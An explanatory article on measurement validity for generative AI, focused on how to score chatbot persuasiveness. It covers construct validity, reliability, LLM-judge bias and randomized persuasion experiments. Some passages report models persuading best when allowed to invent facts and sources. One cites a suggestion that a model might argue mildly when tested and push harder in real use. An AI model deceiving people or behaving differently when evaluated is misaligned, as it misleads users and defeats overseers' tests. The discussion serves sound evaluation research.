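# Measurement validity for generative AI: can persuasiveness and similar traits be scored objectively?

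## What it means to measure a trait of a generative model

Measurement validity is the degree to which evidence supports interpreting a score as a measure of the trait it is named after. Psychologists and educational testers developed the idea for scores of intelligence, personality or writing ability. Researchers now apply it to generative models, which are programs, such as chatbots, that produce text or images in response to a written instruction called a prompt. Developers, researchers and regulators want to say how persuasive, manipulative, creative or sycophantic (inclined to flatter users and agree with them) a model is, but nobody can observe these traits directly.

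A tester who wants to measure a chatbot's persuasiveness could ask readers to rate its essays from 1 to 7. The tester could also have a second language model grade the same essays, or could record people's opinions on an issue before and after they discuss it with the chatbot. Each procedure produces a number that a developer might publish as "persuasiveness".

Different procedures can rank two chatbots differently. Suppose chatbot A tells moving stories and chatbot B writes tidy essays full of expert credentials. Readers might give A 4.8 and B 5.3, and the grading model might prefer B's essay in 60% of pairs, while people move 6 points on a 100-point opinion scale after talking to A and only 4 after talking to B. These numbers are invented, but the pattern is plausible. *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?* (2026) compared language models with people on an online forum where whoever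 opens a discussion confirms which replies changed their view. The models gave less weight to emotional appeals than the people did, and more to signs of credibility. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024), a review of the research, describes the link between how effective an argument seems and how effective it is as relatively weak. When Anthropic, the developer of Claude, tried in 2024 to automate a persuasion study it had run on people, the models' scores did not correlate well with the human ones. So which chatbot is more persuasive can depend on the procedure, and the choice of procedure has to be justified.

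### Constructs, instruments and evidence

A trait like persuasiveness is a construct, something people cannot observe directly and must infer from what they can observe. The instrument is the procedure that produces the score, such as a questionnaire, an experiment, a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule) or an LLM judge (a language model that scores text in place of a human rater).

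Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, illustrate the gap between the two with socioeconomic status. Status can't be observed directly, so a researcher might use income as a proxy, an easier-to-measure stand-in for the construct. That choice assumes something about how income and status relate. Measuring income adds further assumptions. For example, a British benefits system that counted income over a rolling month could treat salaries paid on 30 March and 29 April as a single month's earnings. In the chatbot case, the readers' ratings measure perceived persuasiveness, or how persuasive people judge a message to be. A tester who reports them as a measure of the power to change minds is also using a proxy.

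The meaning of "valid" has changed. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) recounts that testers at first called a test valid for whatever it predicted, and later also asked whether it sampled its subject properly. In 1955, Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl introduced construct validity for attributes that have no single outcome to predict. In 1989, Samuel Messick combined these ideas and attached validity to the interpretation and use of a score, not to the test. For example, ratings of a chatbot's essays could be good evidence that readers find them convincing but poor evidence that the chatbot could swing a vote.

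Messick also named two main ways for an interpretation to fail. A test can leave out part of the construct, as an essay test leaves out everything a persuader does by listening and replying. Or its scores can depend on something else, such as essay length. Testers look for these failures with several kinds of evidence:

| Evidence | What a tester checks | Example for persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|
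| Face | Does the instrument look reasonable? | A colleague objects that the questions test grammar |
| Content | Does it cover the parts of the construct that matter? | The test includes conversations as well as essays |
| Convergent | Do scores agree with other measures of the same construct? | Models with high essay ratings also shift more opinions |
| Discriminant | Do scores differ from measures of other constructs? | The ranking does more than repeat a ranking by general knowledge |
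| Criterion | Do scores go with an outcome outside the test? | Higher-scoring models raise more money for a charity |
| Consequential | What happens when people use the scores? | Developers who train for a high score end up with a model that lies |

Face validity is the weakest of these. As *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms* (2022) points out, failing it counts against a measure, but passing it proves little. Convergent evidence is only as good as the measure used for comparison, and Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) note in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that few AI benchmarks, if any, have a record of validation.

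Discriminant evidence is easy to skip but can be the most revealing kind. Desai's team looked at BBQ, a widely reported test of social bias. One of its items says that Maria and John often go to the gym together, then asks who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model might pick John, but so might a model that reasons badly. Across dozens of models, BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. The item would probably have passed a check of face validity because it looks like a question about bias.

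### Reliability, and what noise does to a correlation

Reliability is the degree to which repeated measurements of the same thing agree. The classical model writes an observed score as

X = T + E

where T, the "true score", is the average that the same instrument would give over endless repetitions, and E is the error on this occasion. Errors average zero and have no relation to T, so the variances add, and reliability is the share of the observed variance that comes from true differences:

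reliability = var(T) / var(X) = var(T) / (var(T) + var(E))

Suppose the true essay scores of a set of chatbots have a variance of 1, and a single reader's rating has an error variance of 4. The reliability of one reader is then 1/(1 + 4), or 0.2. Averaging ratings from 16 independent readers cuts the error variance to 0.25 and raises reliability to 0.8. Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) used this arithmetic to plan their study, *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*. They ran nine automated persuasion tests on the same fifteen models and chose the number of items per test to target a reliability of 0.90.

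Reliability also depends on which models are compared. If the tester keeps the same 16 readers but compares only the strongest chatbots, whose true scores have a variance of 0.25, reliability drops to 0.5. A test that separates weak models from strong ones can therefore be nearly useless for ranking the strong ones, which are usually the ones regulators care about.

Noise matters for validity because it hides relationships. Take two instruments, X and Y, whose errors are unrelated to each other and to the true scores. The errors add nothing to the covariance of X and Y, but they do inflate both variances, and a correlation is a covariance divided by the two standard deviations. Hence the attenuation formula, which goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904:

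r_observed = r_true × √(rel_x × rel_y)

If essay ratings and opinion change truly correlate at 0.8, and their reliabilities are 0.5 and 0.6, the tester will observe a correlation of about 0.8 × √(0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.44. Even a perfect true correlation would appear as about 0.55. Measurement noise lowers the observed figure, so 0.44 doesn't show that essay ratings and opinion change are only loosely related.

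Running the formula backwards estimates what the correlation would be without noise, which can rule out noise as the explanation for a low correlation. Eight of the nine tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues ran were reliable, yet their rankings of the models correlated at only 0.25 on average. Correcting for unreliability, with deliberately pessimistic reliability figures, raised this to 0.29, so the tests disagree for some reason other than random error.

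### Three meanings of "objective"

People who ask for an objective score of persuasiveness may want a score that different scorers agree on, one that doesn't depend on the scorer's values, or one that measures a real quantity. An instrument can meet one of these requirements without meeting the others.

Agreement between raters is the easiest requirement to check, and even that is hard to get from people. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates read pairs of legal arguments written by different models and picked the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, compared with about 90 if both had picked at random.

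Scorers can agree without their scores being independent of values, since they may share a value judgment or follow one written into their instructions. Anthropic's 2024 study shows where such judgments enter. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument for it, and rated it again. Each model wrote its arguments under four prompts, one of which allowed it to invent facts and sources, and the researchers averaged the four results. The deceptive prompt was the most persuasive overall. A tester who doesn't count being misled by a made-up statistic as persuasion would drop that prompt and get a lower average from the same data. Jacobs and Wallach argue that disputes over definitions of fairness are disputes about values, which people should conduct openly rather than hide in the mathematics. The same seems right for persuasiveness. Once a tester has stated the choice,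 people with different values can at least apply the same definition and get the same number.

Most people probably want an "objective" score to track something real, but agreement alone cannot ensure that it does, because the true score T in X = T + E is the average result the instrument gives, including any consistent bias. Jacobs and Wallach use height as an example. A decent ruler's errors cancel out over many readings, but people on dating sites tend to overstate their height, men more than women, so collecting more of these reports only gives a more precise wrong answer.

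An LLM judge can give consistent verdicts and still be biased. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 LLM judges on pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. A judge without position bias would choose the first-placed answer half the time. Two judges in commercial use, Qwen 3 8B and Gemini 2.5 Flash, were off by 19 and 12.5 percentage points, yet their verdicts on repeated runs agreed almost perfectly (above 0.95). Several others, including Claude Opus 4.6, showed almost no position bias, so the flaw isn't inherent in the method. But a tester who checked only repeatability could not have told which judges were biased.

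Agreement with people is stronger evidence that a score is valid, but it isn't conclusive either. *Where Assessment Validation and Responsible AI Meet* (Burstein and LaFlair, 2024) traces automated essay grading back to a 1966 system that relied on a word count. Its makers checked its scores against human graders, and longer essays do tend to be better when students write in good faith. Decades later, researchers invited people to trick a more advanced grader, and long, repetitive essays distorted its scores.

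Two instruments can also agree because they share a component. Desai and colleagues studied what predicts whether two AI benchmarks will rank models alike. When they separated benchmarks scored by an LLM judge from the rest, a shared LLM judge strongly predicted similar rankings, while a shared concept did not predict them at all. When they split scoring methods three ways, a shared concept did predict similar rankings, with about half the weight of a shared method. The attenuation formula is not safe to use when instruments share a component, because it assumes that their errors are unrelated.

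Recording opinions before and after a conversation is a direct way to measure persuasion, but it still relies on what participants report. Anthropic acknowledged that some participants may have reported a change of view because they thought the researchers expected one. As a control, the researchers had people read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and opinions barely moved. This suggests that inattention and random noise had little effect, but it does less to rule out politeness, since a participant who won't budge on the freezing point of water might still report a change of view on the regulation of AI companions to please the researchers.

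Disagreement between tests is more informative than agreement. According to Dementaviciute and colleagues, reliable disagreement shows that the tests cannot all be measuring the same thing, while agreement would not prove that they measure persuasion.

### Why generative models are harder to score than classifiers

Much of this would matter less for a classifier, an older kind of AI system. A spam filter, for example, gives each message one of two labels. A tester runs the filter on messages that people have already labelled and counts the mistakes. People may disagree about borderline messages, but the output is simple and there are existing labels to check it against.

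A chatbot's output is open-ended, and many traits have no answer key to score it against. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and found that 81% scored at least some answers by exact match with a stored solution. That works for arithmetic, but a persuasive essay has no stored solution to match, so a person or a model must judge the essay, or the tester must look for its effects on readers.

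Most of the benchmarks in that review included a definition of the concept being measured, but reviewers classed 48% of the definitions as contested. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that the meaning of such concepts can vary between uses, cultures and languages. They want evaluators to choose an explicit definition from the many everyday meanings, called a systematized concept, before building any test.

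The four prompts in Anthropic's study worked differently for different models, so a persuasiveness score describes a model together with its prompt, and changing the prompt could change how the models rank. The model itself may also change between tests. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, observes that reliability in the classical sense assumes that the thing being measured stays the same between measurements, whereas developers keep retraining and adjusting AI systems. If a chatbot scores differently in June than in March, the difference may be due to measurement noise or to changes in the chatbot.

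Researchers have responded in four ways, which differ mainly in what they would have a tester do first:

- Define the trait explicitly, build an instrument to fit the definition, and validate it before anyone relies on the scores, as Wallach and colleagues and other measurement theorists urge.
- Run experiments on people and score a model by its treatment effect, the average difference it makes to what they believe or do compared with a control group.
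- Use ratings and automated scorers, which are cheap enough to run on every new model, and check how well they predict changed minds.
- Score encounters instead of models, on the view that persuasiveness belongs to a particular conversation with a particular person about a particular subject.

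## The case for defining and validating a measure first

In March 2024, Amy Winecoff and Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a civil-liberties nonprofit, published *Trustworthy AI Needs Trustworthy Measurements* in response to the launch of the US AI Safety Institute at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Winecoff saw the institute as a chance to set practices that companies would actually use. She explained the article's reasoning a month later in the Siegel Family Endowment's *Q&A with Siegel Research Fellow at Center for Democracy & Technology Amy Winecoff*.

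Winecoff studied emotion as a psychologist before moving into data science. Even brain signals can't establish for certain that someone is sad, so emotion researchers often rely on what people report and qualify their conclusions accordingly. Social scientists use the term "operationalization" for the step from a construct, such as sadness, to something measurable. This step can go wrong. For example, a school could measure teaching quality by asking students how much they like their teachers, but students may well prefer a teacher who demands little and shows films.

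Ratings of persuasive messages have a similar weakness, since readers may favour arguments for what they already believe. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes questionnaires that ask people to judge a message's strength independently of whether they agree with it. The tester would have to check whether people can do that.

Winecoff recommends a "sniff test" to catch faults that are visible without statistics. One example comes from Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues, who examined benchmarks that measure social bias. These benchmarks compare the probabilities a model assigns to different wordings of a sentence. A model that assigns a higher probability to "mother" than to "father" in "the ___ was cooking dinner for the children" may have learned a stereotype. But one item compares a civil servant who was a bureaucrat at heart with one who was a bee keeper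 at heart. A careful reader could quickly discard it, because no stereotype contrasts the two.

A benchmark that looks reasonable may still poorly predict what happens when people use the model. For example, a program that screens résumés could be equally accurate for men and women while the companies using it hire more men. Bogen (2025), in *Assessing AI*, cites the 2024 article for this point and writes that scores taken from a model alone often have only a tenuous relationship with its later effects. Bogen also credits the article with the warnings that a number doesn't guarantee a rigorous method and that many evaluations ignore how much a small prompt change can alter a model's output. These problems also apply to measuring persuasiveness. A chatbot that persuaded paid volunteers in a study may reach the public inside an app with a different prompt, where people use it to get help with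 a recipe.

CDT asks fairly little of developers. In comments to NIST a month before the article appeared, CDT (2024) wanted developers to write down their definition of the construct and the exact formula behind the score. It also recommended using several measures for any construct with many dimensions and estimating reliability, even with something as simple as the spread of scores over resampled test sets. These steps matter because if a measure of risk is invalid, a fix that improves the score probably won't reduce the risk. CDT built on the same idea in later advice to lawmakers, for instance by saying that outside experts need enough detail to replicate a developer's tests.

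### From a concept to a score

Wallach and colleagues turn this demand into a four-level procedure. It builds on a 2001 scheme by the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. Political scientists had by then spent decades trying to score contested ideas such as democracy.

The procedure starts from the background concept, the loose set of meanings that people attach to a word. People might use "persuasive" to describe a barrister who wins over a jury, an advert that sells shoes or a con artist. Systematization narrows these meanings to one explicit definition, the systematized concept. Operationalization turns that definition into an instrument, such as an experiment with a fixed script and questionnaire. The tester then applies the instrument to individual cases to get measurements, such as one participant's move from 40 to 52 on an opinion scale.

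Wallach, Desai and Pangakis (2024) observe in an earlier workshop paper, *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, that machine-learning researchers appear to jump straight from the background concept to the instrument. A developer who does this picks a convenient test and labels the result "persuasiveness", leaving readers to interpret the word in their own way.

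A published score summarizes many measurements, so the tester has to define more than the trait. *A Shared Standard for Valid Measurement of Generative AI Systems' Capabilities* extends the scheme to the contexts of interest and the metric. For persuasiveness, the tester would have to specify which users, subjects and settings count, and whether the score is the average change in opinion, the share of people who switch sides or the largest effect on any group. The tester would then have to use statistics to generalize from the conversations in the study to all the others that the score is supposed to cover.

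Separating the levels helps because people often mix up objections to the definition with objections to the instrument. Someone who says that trickery isn't persuasion is disputing the definition. People can join that argument about meaning and values without technical training, and Wallach and colleagues count this broader participation as a main benefit of the framework. A critic who says that a 1-to-7 rating can't show whether anyone changed their mind may fully accept the definition and object only to the instrument. The tester can answer that objection with evidence, such as a comparison between the ratings and recorded changes of opinion.

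A sound measure can also give wrong scores if it is used badly. If people annoyed by a chatbot leave early and the tester averages only over those who stay, its persuasiveness score will be too high. The tester then has to fix the procedure, or go back and decide whether driving people away should count against a chatbot's score.

### Two definitions of persuasiveness

Writers on AI disagree about how to define persuasion. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, defines it as changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can inspect and reject, and treats deception as manipulation instead. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, defines it as a loose family of abilities for influencing people to do what the persuader wants, explicitly including deception, relationship-building and hijacking attention.

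Neither description is precise enough to test. The table restates each more precisely, as a systematized concept, and lists an instrument that would suit it.

| | Reasoned persuasion | Directed influence |
|---|---|---|
| Systematized concept | How far a model changes adults' agreement with a claim by giving reasons they can inspect, leaving out any change that rests on false statements | How far a model, free to use any means, raises the share of adults who take an action that its operator chose |
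| Instrument | Randomly assign people to discuss the claim or an unrelated subject with the model. Correct every false statement it made about the claim, then record agreement | Randomly assign people to two weeks of contact with a model that is pursuing the goal or one that isn't. Count who takes the action |
| One measurement | A participant's agreement after the corrections | Whether a participant signed a petition |
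| Score | Difference in average agreement between the groups | Difference between the groups in the percentage who signed |
| Main weakness | A correction may not undo all of a false statement's effect | Ethics rules limit how far the model may deceive or pressure people |

In an invented example, chatbot C moves people 7 points in conversation, and 6 of those points remain after the corrections. Chatbot D moves them 10 points, but only 4 remain. Over two weeks, C raises the share who sign by 9 percentage points and D by 14. C scores higher on reasoned persuasion and D on directed influence, and more data would not settle which is "really" more persuasive. A regulator worried about fraud would probably want the directed-influence score, while a broadcaster choosing a chatbot to explain a referendum would want the reasoned-persuasion score.

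The most common kind of experiment, which records opinions before and after a single conversation, doesn't exactly fit either definition. It counts opinion change that rests on invented facts, so it doesn't measure reasoned persuasion alone. It also leaves out repeated contact and action, which matter for directed influence. Such experiments still have value, but they measure a third concept, something like "immediate change in stated opinion by whatever means the prompt allowed", and testers should name the score accordingly.

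### How much evidence a claim needs

Current practice falls short of this standard. Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences on machine learning and language processing. For each benchmark, the reviewers recorded the phenomenon it was supposed to capture, the task, the scoring, and the claims its makers drew from the results. Only about half of the papers offered any justification of construct validity, and 16% used statistical methods to compare models. The review did not cover tests that developers run privately, which could be better or worse.

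The review ends by recommending that benchmark builders define the phenomenon, measure it and nothing else, sample items that represent the task, acknowledge the limits of any data they reuse, prepare for contamination (test items that have leaked into training data), compare models statistically, analyse the errors, and justify the benchmark's validity. Persuasiveness has to be defined early because the definition determines what a test should exclude. A model that knows more about a subject will probably argue better about it. That knowledge seems to be part of the trait if persuasiveness means reasoned persuasion, but a tester who wanted to isolate skill at handling people would have to control for it by giving every model the same facts.

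The eight recommendations don't specify how much evidence is enough. *Measurement to Meaning* (2025) argues that a claim needs stronger justification the further it is from what was measured. The paper distinguishes a criterion, which a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy on linear algebra textbook questions, from a construct, such as "mathematical reasoning", which has to be inferred from problem sets and expert judgement.

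Stanford HAI's *Validating Claims About AI*, a policy brief on the same work, explains how the gap grew. Researchers once used benchmarks such as ImageNet, a large image-classification test, mainly to compare methods, and methods that did better on them tended to lead to better models elsewhere. Now people treat a model's score as a proxy for its real-world usefulness, often without enough evidence that the proxy is valid. CDT's 2024 comments to NIST contain an example. OpenAI had described GPT-4's performance as state of the art in 24 languages, based on an English benchmark it had machine-translated. The score supported a claim about translated exam questions, but it was weak evidence of how the model would serve speakers of those languages, who might ask about things no English exam covers.

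A persuasiveness score can support claims of very different sizes:

- "In this study, the model moved participants 4 points further than the control group on these ten issues." This is close to a criterion. Random assignment and an honest account of who dropped out are most of what it needs.
- "The model is more persuasive than the one it replaces." Now the tester needs a definition, a wider range of issues, and some reason to think that the result doesn't hang on one prompt.
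- "The model could swing an election." This needs evidence about turnout, rival messages and how long opinions last. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that strong results in studies have not carried over to the world outside them.

NIST lists construct validity among the hard open questions in AI measurement. In the notice for its 2026 draft guidance, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, the agency writes that consistent practices for valid, transparent and reproducible evaluations "are only beginning to emerge".

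### What validity is

Measurement theorists have disagreed for seventy years about what counts as successfully validating a measure, and a persuasiveness score would have to meet different requirements depending on whose answer is used.

Cronbach and Meehl, in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), tied the meaning of a construct to a "nomological network", a web of laws that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. A test gains support when its scores match the network's predictions. For persuasiveness, a tester might predict that a model's score will rise when the model can look up relevant facts, and that it will be near zero for claims nobody doubts. If a prediction fails, the test or the theory is wrong, but the failure alone doesn't show which. But researchers have few firm laws about how language models persuade, so a poor test could pass the few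 predictions available.

Messick held that validity belongs to the interpretation and use of a score, so he would want separate evidence for each use of a persuasiveness score, including evidence about its social consequences. The tester would have to monitor how the score affects behaviour. If developers start training models to avoid the ten issues in the test, the score will fall, but it will no longer measure how persuasive the models are.

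Michael Kane made this approach more workable. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013) he asks testers to lay out the chain of inferences from a performance to a decision, and then to check the weakest links. For a persuasiveness score, the chain might run as follows:

1. Scoring: the movement of a slider reflects a change of opinion, not politeness.
2. Generalization: the result would hold for other issues and participants of the same kind.
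3. Extrapolation: it would hold for ordinary users outside the study.
4. Decision: a score above some threshold justifies a particular action.

Each link needs its own evidence, and more data of one kind doesn't repair another link. Take generalization. Suppose one model beats another by 2 points on average over ten issues, but the size of its lead varies from issue to issue with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the ten are a random sample of issues, the standard error of the average lead is about

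4 / √10 ≈ 1.3 points

even with an unlimited number of participants per issue. A 2-point lead could easily be an accident of which issues the tester chose. The remedy is more issues, and recruiting another ten thousand people for the same ten would do almost nothing.

Denny Borsboom, Gideon Mellenbergh and Jaap van Heerden thought this whole tradition had neglected what validity means. In *The Concept of Validity* (2004), they argue that a test is valid for measuring an attribute if the attribute exists and differences in it cause differences in the scores. They consider correlations insufficient, because scores can correlate for many reasons, and want a theory of how the attribute produces the responses. In the balance-scale task from developmental psychology, for example, children predict which way a beam will tip. Children who attend only to weight get different items wrong from children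 who also consider distance from the pivot, so the pattern of answers shows which rule a child used.

This standard explains what is wrong with the bias benchmark BBQ. Its accuracy scores track reasoning ability, so something other than bias seems to cause much of the difference in scores. The standard is harder to satisfy for persuasiveness, because an experiment can show that conversations with a model changed minds without showing that a single property, persuasiveness, changed them. One model might succeed by presenting many facts and another by flattery. *From Prompts to Constructs* raises the same doubt about personality and other psychological traits in language models. When researchers give models tests designed for people, the answers are brittle, and some of the traits the researchers report may be "measurement phantoms", or statistical artifacts.

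A tester could look for a cause by intervening. To test whether models persuade by supplying checkable facts, the tester can limit the number of facts per reply and see whether the score falls as predicted. That would be much better evidence than another correlation. Still, Borsboom's requirement seems too strict as a condition for using a score at all. A cost-of-living index has no single underlying cause, but it's useful for setting pensions. Someone who wants to know whether a model's effect on voters is above some limit can treat the score as a summary of effects and follow Kane's chain. Claiming that a model is persuasive by nature, and will be so in untested situations, requires something closer to what Borsboom and colleagues ask for.

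### Cost, disagreement and changing models

Validating even a single questionnaire takes a lot of work. *To Trust or Distrust Trust Measures* (2024) tested one about trust in automation, using a large online experiment with preregistered hypotheses. The researchers tested whether the items measured one thing or two (trust and distrust), compared the scores with other measures, calculated internal consistency, and checked that people gave higher scores to a trustworthy system than to an untrustworthy one.

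A persuasiveness test is harder still, because the things it compares are models, and each model needs its own crowd of participants. Suppose that opinions after a conversation have a standard deviation of 20 points, and the tester wants an 80% chance of detecting a 2-point difference between two models. A standard rule of thumb gives

n ≈ 16 × 20² / 2² = 1,600 people per model

To check a cheap automated test against human results for ten models, the tester would need 16,000 people. If the two sets of scores correlated at 0.6, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.05 to 0.89, so the tester still wouldn't know whether the automated test was excellent or useless.

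Defenders can reply that the work of validating an instrument serves every model that testers later score with it. Weidinger, Raji and colleagues (2025) note in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* that ad hoc, case-by-case testing rarely scales, which is a reason to develop shared instruments. Testers can also find many faults by spending an afternoon reading the items, and it would be foolish to recruit 16,000 people for a test that fails this basic check.

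AI may reduce some of the other burdens. Dell and Rambachan (2026) point out in *Construct Validity*, a lecture for economists, that AI makes it easier to generate and try alternative definitions of a concept. A tester could score the same transcripts under two definitions, reasoned persuasion and directed influence, and see whether the ranking of models changes. But somebody still has to choose between the definitions, and having more of them could even hurt. Bogen warns that organizations testing their own systems may select the methods most likely to flatter them. A developer with forty candidate definitions has more chances to find a flattering one. The obvious safeguard is to fix the definition and the threshold before seeing any results.

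The speed of model development is a harder problem. In its 2025 response to a draft report on AI policy in California, CDT observed that developers increasingly release frequent small updates, each too minor for its own safety report, that can add up to a considerable change. One validation study can cover many models only while the new ones resemble those it tested. A test that predicted whether people changed their minds when models differed mainly in fluency might stop predicting this once models differ in how well they detect a listener's mood. The best available answer is probably to repeat a small human study on a few new models at intervals, and to withdraw the test when its predictions start to fail. This takes less work than full validation, but developers will still release models faster than the studies can be done, so people will be relying on a test checked only on older models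 in the meantime.

The framework asks for an explicit definition but doesn't require everyone to agree on it, which makes disagreement about definitions less damaging. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari, 2025) takes this approach to unfairness, a concept at least as contested as persuasion. It adopts one account of unfairness, based on fair equality of chances, and proposes to systematize the concept through it. People who reject that account can see exactly what they are rejecting. Winecoff admits that this is uncomfortable for companies, since a concrete definition also shows what a company has decided not to prioritize.

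But people who agree on a goal can still disagree about how to measure it. Bogen describes how the lending company Upstart worked with an independent monitor to find out whether a different lending model could be just as accurate while treating groups more equally. The two reached an impasse over how the measurements should account for statistical uncertainty. A regulator who writes "persuasiveness" into a rule should expect similar disputes about thresholds and margins of error, even with a good definition.

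Insisting on rigour can also delay useful work. Bogen, although a co-author of the 2024 article, accepts that too much emphasis on method can leave important questions unanswered when no consensus method exists yet. Bogen's own report describes Gender Shades, a study that compared how often commercial systems misidentified gender from faces across combinations of gender and skin tone. The study used one narrow metric, and its researchers credit that approach with pushing three major providers to reduce the disparities substantially. *Measurement to Meaning* suggests that so little validation was enough because the researchers claimed that the systems made more errors on some groups, and they had counted those errors directly. A persuasiveness test could be just as quick if its makers limited themselves to a claim as close to the data.

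Another criticism is that validating a measure does not remove the pressures on those who test with it. Gasser et al. (2026), in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, argue that the same competitive pressures and incentives shape both AI models and the tests that certify them, so a model may behave differently under test than in use. They would rather govern through continuing inquiry than through benchmarks. A model might, for example, argue mildly in anything that resembles a study and push harder elsewhere. Even a careful definition of persuasiveness would not reveal this, but comparing test conversations with real ones might. A measurement theorist would call that comparison a check of criterion validity. It requires records of real use, and developers hold most of them.

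## The case for measuring changes in people

Experimenters consider a model persuasive if people who talk to it end up with different opinions from the ones they would otherwise have held. That makes persuasiveness a causal effect, which researchers can measure the way they measure the effect of a drug. Testers then don't have to judge whether an argument sounds convincing. Experimenters think the trouble starts with such judgments, and raters often disagree about them.

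Testers can measure changes in people without a theory of persuasion. A model that relies on statistics and one that relies on charm get scores on the same scale, and a score of zero means the conversation made no difference on average. Experimenters can also argue that their scores need less validation than ratings used as a proxy, because a trial records something much closer to the change itself.

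### The average treatment effect

Each participant has two possible final opinions. Call person i's opinion after a persuasive conversation Y_i(1), and the same person's opinion without one Y_i(0). The average treatment effect is

ATE = average of [Y_i(1) − Y_i(0)] over all participants

Nobody can observe the same person's final opinion both with and without the persuasive conversation. But if researchers randomly assign people to have the conversation or not, the two groups will be alike on average in everything else, including age, politics and stubbornness. The difference between their average final opinions then estimates the average treatment effect (ATE).

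Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues used this design in *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, which *Science* published in December 2025. They recruited British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant passed a short writing test, received a political issue at random, rated their agreement with statements about it from 0 to 100, and explained their view in writing. People in the persuasion group then exchanged messages with a language model instructed to persuade them of a particular stance. These conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes. Afterwards everyone answered the opinion questions again.

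Suppose the issue is a congestion charge, and both groups start with an average of 48. Afterwards the persuasion group averages 57 and the control group 50. The persuasion group rose by 9 points, but the control group rose by 2 without hearing any argument, perhaps because the questions made people think. So the estimated effect is 57 − 50, or 7 points.

Random assignment would make this comparison fair even without the first set of answers. The first answers make it more precise, because most of the variation in final opinions comes from differences people already had at the start. In *The AI's Poker Face* (2026), a trial of voice chatbots, opinions before and after correlated at 0.94 in the control group. The first answer therefore accounted for about 88% of the variance in the second (0.94²), which a tester can remove with a regression.

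An average change of 7 points doesn't show how many people changed their minds. Everyone may have moved by 7 points, or one person in ten by 70. The average also depends on who takes part. Hackenburg and colleagues' conversations moved people by 9.4 points on average, but moved those who initially disagreed with the stance by 15.2. A tester who recruited only opponents would give the same models much higher scores.

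### What the control group does

A treatment effect is a comparison, so the score also depends on what happens to the control group. In one trial, Hackenburg's team had some people read a 200-word persuasive message by OpenAI's GPT-4o instead of talking to it. The message moved opinions by 6.1 points relative to a control group that had no persuasive conversation. Talking to GPT-4o moved them 2.9 points more than the message did. A tester could therefore report that talking to GPT-4o has an effect of about 9 points, or of about 3 if the control group read the message.

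Both figures would be correct. The larger one measures how far a conversation with GPT-4o moves people, and the smaller one measures how much further it moves them than a leaflet does. In an earlier and much smaller project, *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (2025), Argyle, Busby and colleagues found that interactive messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. An advantage of 3 points is easy to miss in a small sample, but the results may also differ because the two teams studied different issues in different countries.

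A tester could give the control group a plain list of the facts that the model uses. The comparison would then exclude the effect of the facts and measure only what the model adds by presenting them well and answering objections. This would suit only a tester who wants to isolate skill at handling people.

Recent trials most often give the control group a neutral chat, which accounts for any effect of simply talking to a chatbot. For example, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) had its control group discuss a non-political topic with an AI. The effect of talking to a chatbot could matter in *DeliberationBench* (2026), whose control group talked to the chatbot about travel. Six of the study's twelve topics concerned how people and chatbots should interact, and a chat about anything might change someone's views on that.

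### Three elections

A tester can also compare two persuaders who argue for opposite sides, without using a neutral group. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues did this in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, a set of experiments that *Nature* published in December 2025. Before the 2024 US presidential election, they asked 2,306 Americans to place themselves on a scale from 0 (for Kamala Harris) to 100 (for Donald Trump) and to write about the policy issue or personal quality that mattered most to them. Participants then had a three-round conversation with an AI that used what they had written to argue for one of the candidates, chosen at random.

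After the conversations, people who had talked to the pro-Trump AI stood 2.9 points closer to Trump than people who had talked to the pro-Harris AI. This gap combines the effects of both AIs, which argued for opposite candidates. If the effects were equal, each AI moved people by only about 1.4 points. News reports such as The Star's *Studies* (2025) gave a larger figure, almost 4 points, for Trump supporters who shifted towards Harris. The 2.9-point figure covers all participants, including those who already agreed with the AI.

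The gaps were larger in the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, at 10.0 and 9.9 points when the AI could argue as it liked. When the researchers told it to avoid facts and evidence, the gaps fell to about 4 points in Canada and 2 in Poland. A tester who used only the restrictive prompt would have concluded that the same models were weak persuaders.

A fourth experiment, on a Massachusetts proposal to legalize psychedelic drugs, used both kinds of comparison. The researchers randomly gave strong opponents either an AI that argued for legalization or a control AI, and the arguments raised support by 14.8 points. Among strong supporters, hearing the case against legalization lowered support by 5.6 points relative to their own control group. People in the middle had no control AI, and support differed by 22.7 points between those who heard the case for legalization and those who heard the case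 against. The samples were small, with about 50 opponents in each group. The 22.7 is not directly comparable with the 14.8, because it combines the effects of two chatbots arguing opposite sides, while the 14.8 measures the effect of one.

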